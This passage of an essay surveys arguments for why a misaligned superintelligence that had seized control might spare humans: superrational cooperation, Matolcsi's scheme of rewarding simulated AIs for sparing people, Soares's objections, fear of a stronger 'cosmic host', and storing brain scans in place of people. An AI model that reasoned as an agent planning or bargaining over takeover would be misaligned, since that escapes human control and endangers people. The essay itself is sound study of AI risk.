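I think the argument wouldn't cover most present-day humans. A few people accept it, but most have never heard of it, and someone who cooperates out of decency or habit isn't doing the reasoning that would link their choice to an AI's.

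Correlation also comes in degrees. Suppose two players can each give the other *B* at a cost of *b*. Let *p* be the probability that the other player cooperates if you do, and *q* the probability that it cooperates if you don't. Cooperating pays only if

*B* > *b* / (*p* − *q*)

If the two players make the same choice 80% of the time, *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, so the recipient has to gain at least 5/3 of what the giver gives up. If an AI's choice shifted the probability of a human's choice by only one in a thousand, the recipient would have to gain a thousand times what the giver gives up. Oesterheld suggests that the choices of two AIs built on the same decision theory may correlate more strongly than those of two people. He leaves open how the condition extends to larger groups.

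Even humans who belonged to the group might get little, because impartial weights needn't be equal and humans would have far fewer resources than a merged AI. If a millionaire and a beggar gave equal weight to both their goals, the millionaire would spend half her money on the beggar's wishes and get almost nothing back, so she wouldn't join. Oesterheld prefers weights that give everyone the same gain from taking part, perhaps adjusted for the resources each contributes.

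An AI could be more generous if it chose the weights as though it didn't yet know whether it would be the superintelligence or the humans. Decision theorists call an agent updateless if it keeps to the plan it would have chosen before learning its own situation. Oesterheld favours this approach and gives an example in which two agents agree on how to share cake before they know which flavour a machine will make. One of them then learns that the flavour suits the other and would like to renegotiate, but before the flavour was known, both could expect to do better if neither was able to renegotiate. An AI would have to apply the same principle after learning that it was the superintelligence.

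#### Weight through distant sympathisers

Humans are more likely to enter the sum indirectly, because someone with weight in it cares about them. Suppose that distant civilisations have a thousandth of the total weight, and that a thousandth of their concern is for the welfare of strangers like us. Human welfare then has an indirect weight of one in a million, about a thousand times the rough minimum for keeping Earth. As with any small weight, this helps only if those civilisations want existing people to go on living where they are, rather than wanting as many happy lives as possible.

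Oesterheld thinks superrationality matters little for how agents on Earth treat one another, because they usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide. His argument therefore gives an AI more reason to serve distant strangers than to serve people nearby.

### Payment from worlds where humans succeed

Humans who lose control of AI may have nothing to trade, but humans who keep control could have a great deal. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (David Matolcsi, 2024) proposes that those who keep control should trade on the others' behalf.

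Matolcsi proposes that if humanity builds a superintelligence that shares its values and goes on to settle much of the universe, it should run many simulations of societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations would be good enough that a young AI couldn't tell it was in one. Some of the simulated AIs would seize power. If such an AI left people free on Earth, and rewrote itself to keep doing so for at least a billion years, the simulators would reveal themselves and give it 10 real planets. If it harmed people, or delayed rewriting itself while it tested whether it was in a simulation, it would get at best a server to run on.

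A misaligned AI that really has taken over the Earth can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations. Let *p* be the probability that it is. For an AI that wants paperclips, sparing people gains 10 planets with probability *p* and gives up one planet with probability 1 − *p*. Sparing people is the better choice if 10*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/11 (about 9%). This is true even if the AI still gives zero weight to people's welfare.

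Matolcsi listed what he would pay for different kinds of treatment.

| What the AI does | Reward in planets |
|---|---|
| Leaves everyone alive and free on Earth | 10 |
| Also makes improvements that people approve of | 20 |
| Kills some people while taking over | Less than 10, falling with the number of deaths |
| Permanently leaves at least some people alive and free | At least 2 |
| Kills everyone but runs them as software | 2, if the copies have experiences like ours |

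These rewards affect what people would get. Suppose the AI gives up one planet by sparing Earth and practically nothing by running everyone as software. Sparing Earth is then worth 10*p* − (1 − *p*) to the AI, and keeping the software is worth 2*p*. The AI spares Earth only if *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. At any lower probability, it does better by killing everyone and keeping copies.

#### Who would pay

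Matolcsi expects the money to come from people who are alive now, fear for their friends and families, and might one day control part of the universe. He promises to contribute himself. A commenter doubted that such promises mean much, comparing them to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books. Matolcsi replied that a child who solemnly vowed to spend only a hundred-millionth of the fortune that way would usually keep the vow. Another participant argued that a young AI couldn't know whether people would pay, but would still accept the deal if it put the chance at one half. By the formula above, an even chance of payment would raise the necessary *p* from 9% to about 17%.

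The AI might give up more than a planet, because sparing people could delay its expansion. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would reduce the resources it could reach by at most one part in a hundred million. If the winners divided the universe equally among 8 billion people, the shares of 80 people would cover that loss.

But the lucky outcomes have to pay for all the unlucky ones. Let *s* be the probability that humans succeed, *R* the total reward they pay if they do, and *c* what an AI gives up by sparing people if they fail. An AI that adds up its gains and losses across all these outcomes accepts the deal if

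*sR* > (1 − *s*)*c*

If humans succeed one time in ten, *R* must be more than nine times *c*, so the deal would take the shares of at least 720 people instead of 80. If they succeed one time in a million, *R* must be nearly a million times *c*, so the deal would take the shares of nearly 80 million people.

The number of simulations doesn't appear in this condition. For an AI that reasons this way, one simulation that gives it 10 million planets is as good as a million that give it 10 each. Matolcsi would still run many, because he thinks the first AI to take over might reason more crudely and consider only how likely it is to be in a simulation.

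The winners in this deal give up several planets to save one elsewhere, so people who want as many good lives as possible would lose by it, and Matolcsi accepts this. The deal makes sense for those who care more about not dying than about how much of the universe people fill.

#### Soares's objections

Nate Soares argued in an earlier essay that decision theory doesn't oblige AIs to be generous. If people ask an AI for half the universe and offer its simulated copies less than half in return, it loses by agreeing. People also can't compensate an AI with what it gives them. If they threaten to punish simulated AIs that refuse, a sensible AI will ignore them, because giving in would invite more threats. Matolcsi accepts all of this. He proposes that people ask for one planet and offer ten in return, which would come from outcomes in which humans won without the AI's help.

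Soares doubted that the winners would have enough resources to do this. His argument uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which chance quantum events split history into branches. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of success may be unsure whether it succeeds in nearly all branches or almost none, rather than believing that it succeeds in 20% of them. If success would have required 75 lucky coin tosses, humanity succeeds in only about one branch in 4 × 10²². Soares estimated that the survivors would then struggle to get back a single star, even in exchange for everything they had.

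Branches that split off earlier could contain many more survivors, but Soares pointed out that those survivors would have many more doomed civilisations to rescue and less attachment to this one. They would also have to outbid everyone else who wanted something from the AI. For instance, an AI in another branch might offer it paperclips in exchange for staples.

Matolcsi replied that the winners needn't be close copies of us, because any civilisation unsure of its own success has a reason to join such a scheme as insurance. In the same discussion, Ryan Greenblatt guessed that naturally evolved species, rather than AIs that replaced them, control about half of all resources. He thought that even if they controlled only a thousandth, they could prevent the worst slaughter using little of what they had.

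Another difficulty is that the winners wouldn't know the goals of the losers' AI, which might value gold obelisks rather than paperclips. Matolcsi answers that they could simulate the development of many AIs and devote resources to each goal in proportion to how often it arose. A victorious AI could also run its own simulations to reward young AIs for ignoring people. Matolcsi expects humans to outbid it, because some people would give many planets to save the Earth, whereas an AI with linear goals would never give more than one planet to gain one.

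The two men settled part of their argument when they began to draw up a bet. Soares withdrew his claim that simulators would waste most of their effort on civilisations that never existed, because simulators could wait until a real species nearby was about to lose control of its AI. But he thought this made the simulations unnecessary, because a powerful civilisation could introduce itself to the AI and buy its makers openly. An AI that expected such buyers would have a reason to save copies of its makers. Soares still expects the buyers to include many aliens with odd purposes, and says people should expect whatever future they get to be weird rather than nice.

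#### When the AIs merge

Matolcsi's plan requires the AI to bind itself early, because a much more capable AI might work out that it isn't in a simulation. A merger between mature AIs could therefore come too late. But if one of them had already bound itself and all its successors to leave people alone, the other would have to accept that promise or do without the merger. According to the estimates of the resources needed to spare Earth, it should accept. If neither AI had made such a promise, their joint successor would consider the question afresh, with much better evidence about whether anyone would reward it for sparing people.

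### Sparing the weak in case you are weak

An AI might also spare humans because it could one day be at someone else's mercy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the powers that may already dominate the wider universe the "cosmic host". A new superintelligence might be wise to follow their norms. A norm against destroying weaker civilisations would benefit any AI that wasn't sure of being the strongest.

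Oesterheld gives an example in which restraint needs no enforcement. The leader of an advanced civilisation finds a primitive one, and advisers recommend destroying it for its resources. Civilisations tend to conceal their strength, so nobody knows which is the most powerful. If leaders in this position reason alike, a leader who attacks should expect stronger civilisations to attack too, and one who holds back can hope they will show the same restraint.

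Sparing Earth would take only about a billionth of a merged AI's resources, so even a faint hope of benefiting could be reason enough to do it. Suppose the AI sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting a stronger power, and that sparing humans would raise its chance of surviving the meeting by one in ten thousand. If survival would save everything it has, sparing them is worth one ten-millionth of its resources, a hundred times what it gives up.

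Only one party to the merger has to believe this. Under Critch and Russell's rule, the successor judges each party's interests by that party's own beliefs. If A accepts the figures above and B is certain that no stronger power exists, the successor still spares Earth as long as A has more than about 1% of the weight.

The argument is weaker if AIs can work out where they rank. The strongest has nothing to fear, so it attacks. The second strongest can predict this, sees that restraint won't protect it, and attacks too, and the same reasoning applies to each weaker AI in turn. Oesterheld again proposes that agents commit themselves before they learn their rank. Stronger powers might also have no interest in how an AI treats the weak. Matolcsi concedes that so many different beings might be running simulations that an AI couldn't guess what they wanted and would pursue its own goals.

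#### Whether the rule covers humans

An AI could adopt one of several rules, such as sparing every weaker civilisation, every weaker agent that reasons superrationally, or every weaker AI. Any of these rules would protect the AI if stronger powers followed it, but only the first and broadest would clearly protect humans. Oesterheld warns that an agent that looks for a convenient limit on whom to count should expect stronger agents to do the same, and their limits may exclude it. However, the only limit he considers safe is to count superrational agents and no one else, which would exclude most humans.

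A very broad rule could cause a different problem. An AI required to spare every creature weaker than itself would also have obligations to animals, and might protect them from people.

In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Joe Carlsmith describes norms that would suit humans better. He calls an agent nice if it gives some weight to what others want simply because they want it. He also stresses boundaries, which let people with different values do as they like with what is theirs. He imagines a group of law-abiding people who spend all their spare money on paperclips. A liberal society would leave them alone, and he thinks a powerful visitor to a planet of peaceful paperclip-makers should mostly do the same. An AI that followed these norms would leave the Earth to humans if it accepted that the Earth was theirs, although Carlsmith admits it is hard to say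 when something comes to belong to someone.

He is describing human ethics, though, and says he isn't claiming that many kinds of agents would arrive at it. An AI that was nice in his sense would already have some concern for humans, so it would add to their indirect weight in the usual way. An AI that wasn't nice would respect the boundary only if someone strong enough enforced it, or if the AI expected its own restraint to correlate with restraint by others.

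#### Keeping records instead of people

A merged AI that spares humans out of prudence would do as little as it could to comply. If the norm is only that nobody may wipe out a weaker civilisation, the AI could scan everyone's brain, store the scans and use the Earth for its factories. If a stronger power objected, it could offer to bring people back. An AI that hoped to sell its makers to aliens would have the same reason to keep records, and it wouldn't need to preserve life on Earth either.

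Carlsmith's norms would forbid this, because people's bodies are their own and most people wouldn't agree to the exchange. Oesterheld's reasoning also counts against it. An AI that wants paperclips would gain little if a stronger power stored a copy of it and then used its factories for something else. The AI hopes for restraint that serves its goals, so it should respect the goals of others in turn, including most humans' wish to go on living on Earth.

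But this applies only to an AI that expects stronger powers to reason as it does. An AI that merely fears punishment or hopes for a reward has to satisfy whoever would punish or reward it. If they would accept stored minds, the AI has no reason to keep the Earth habitable as well.
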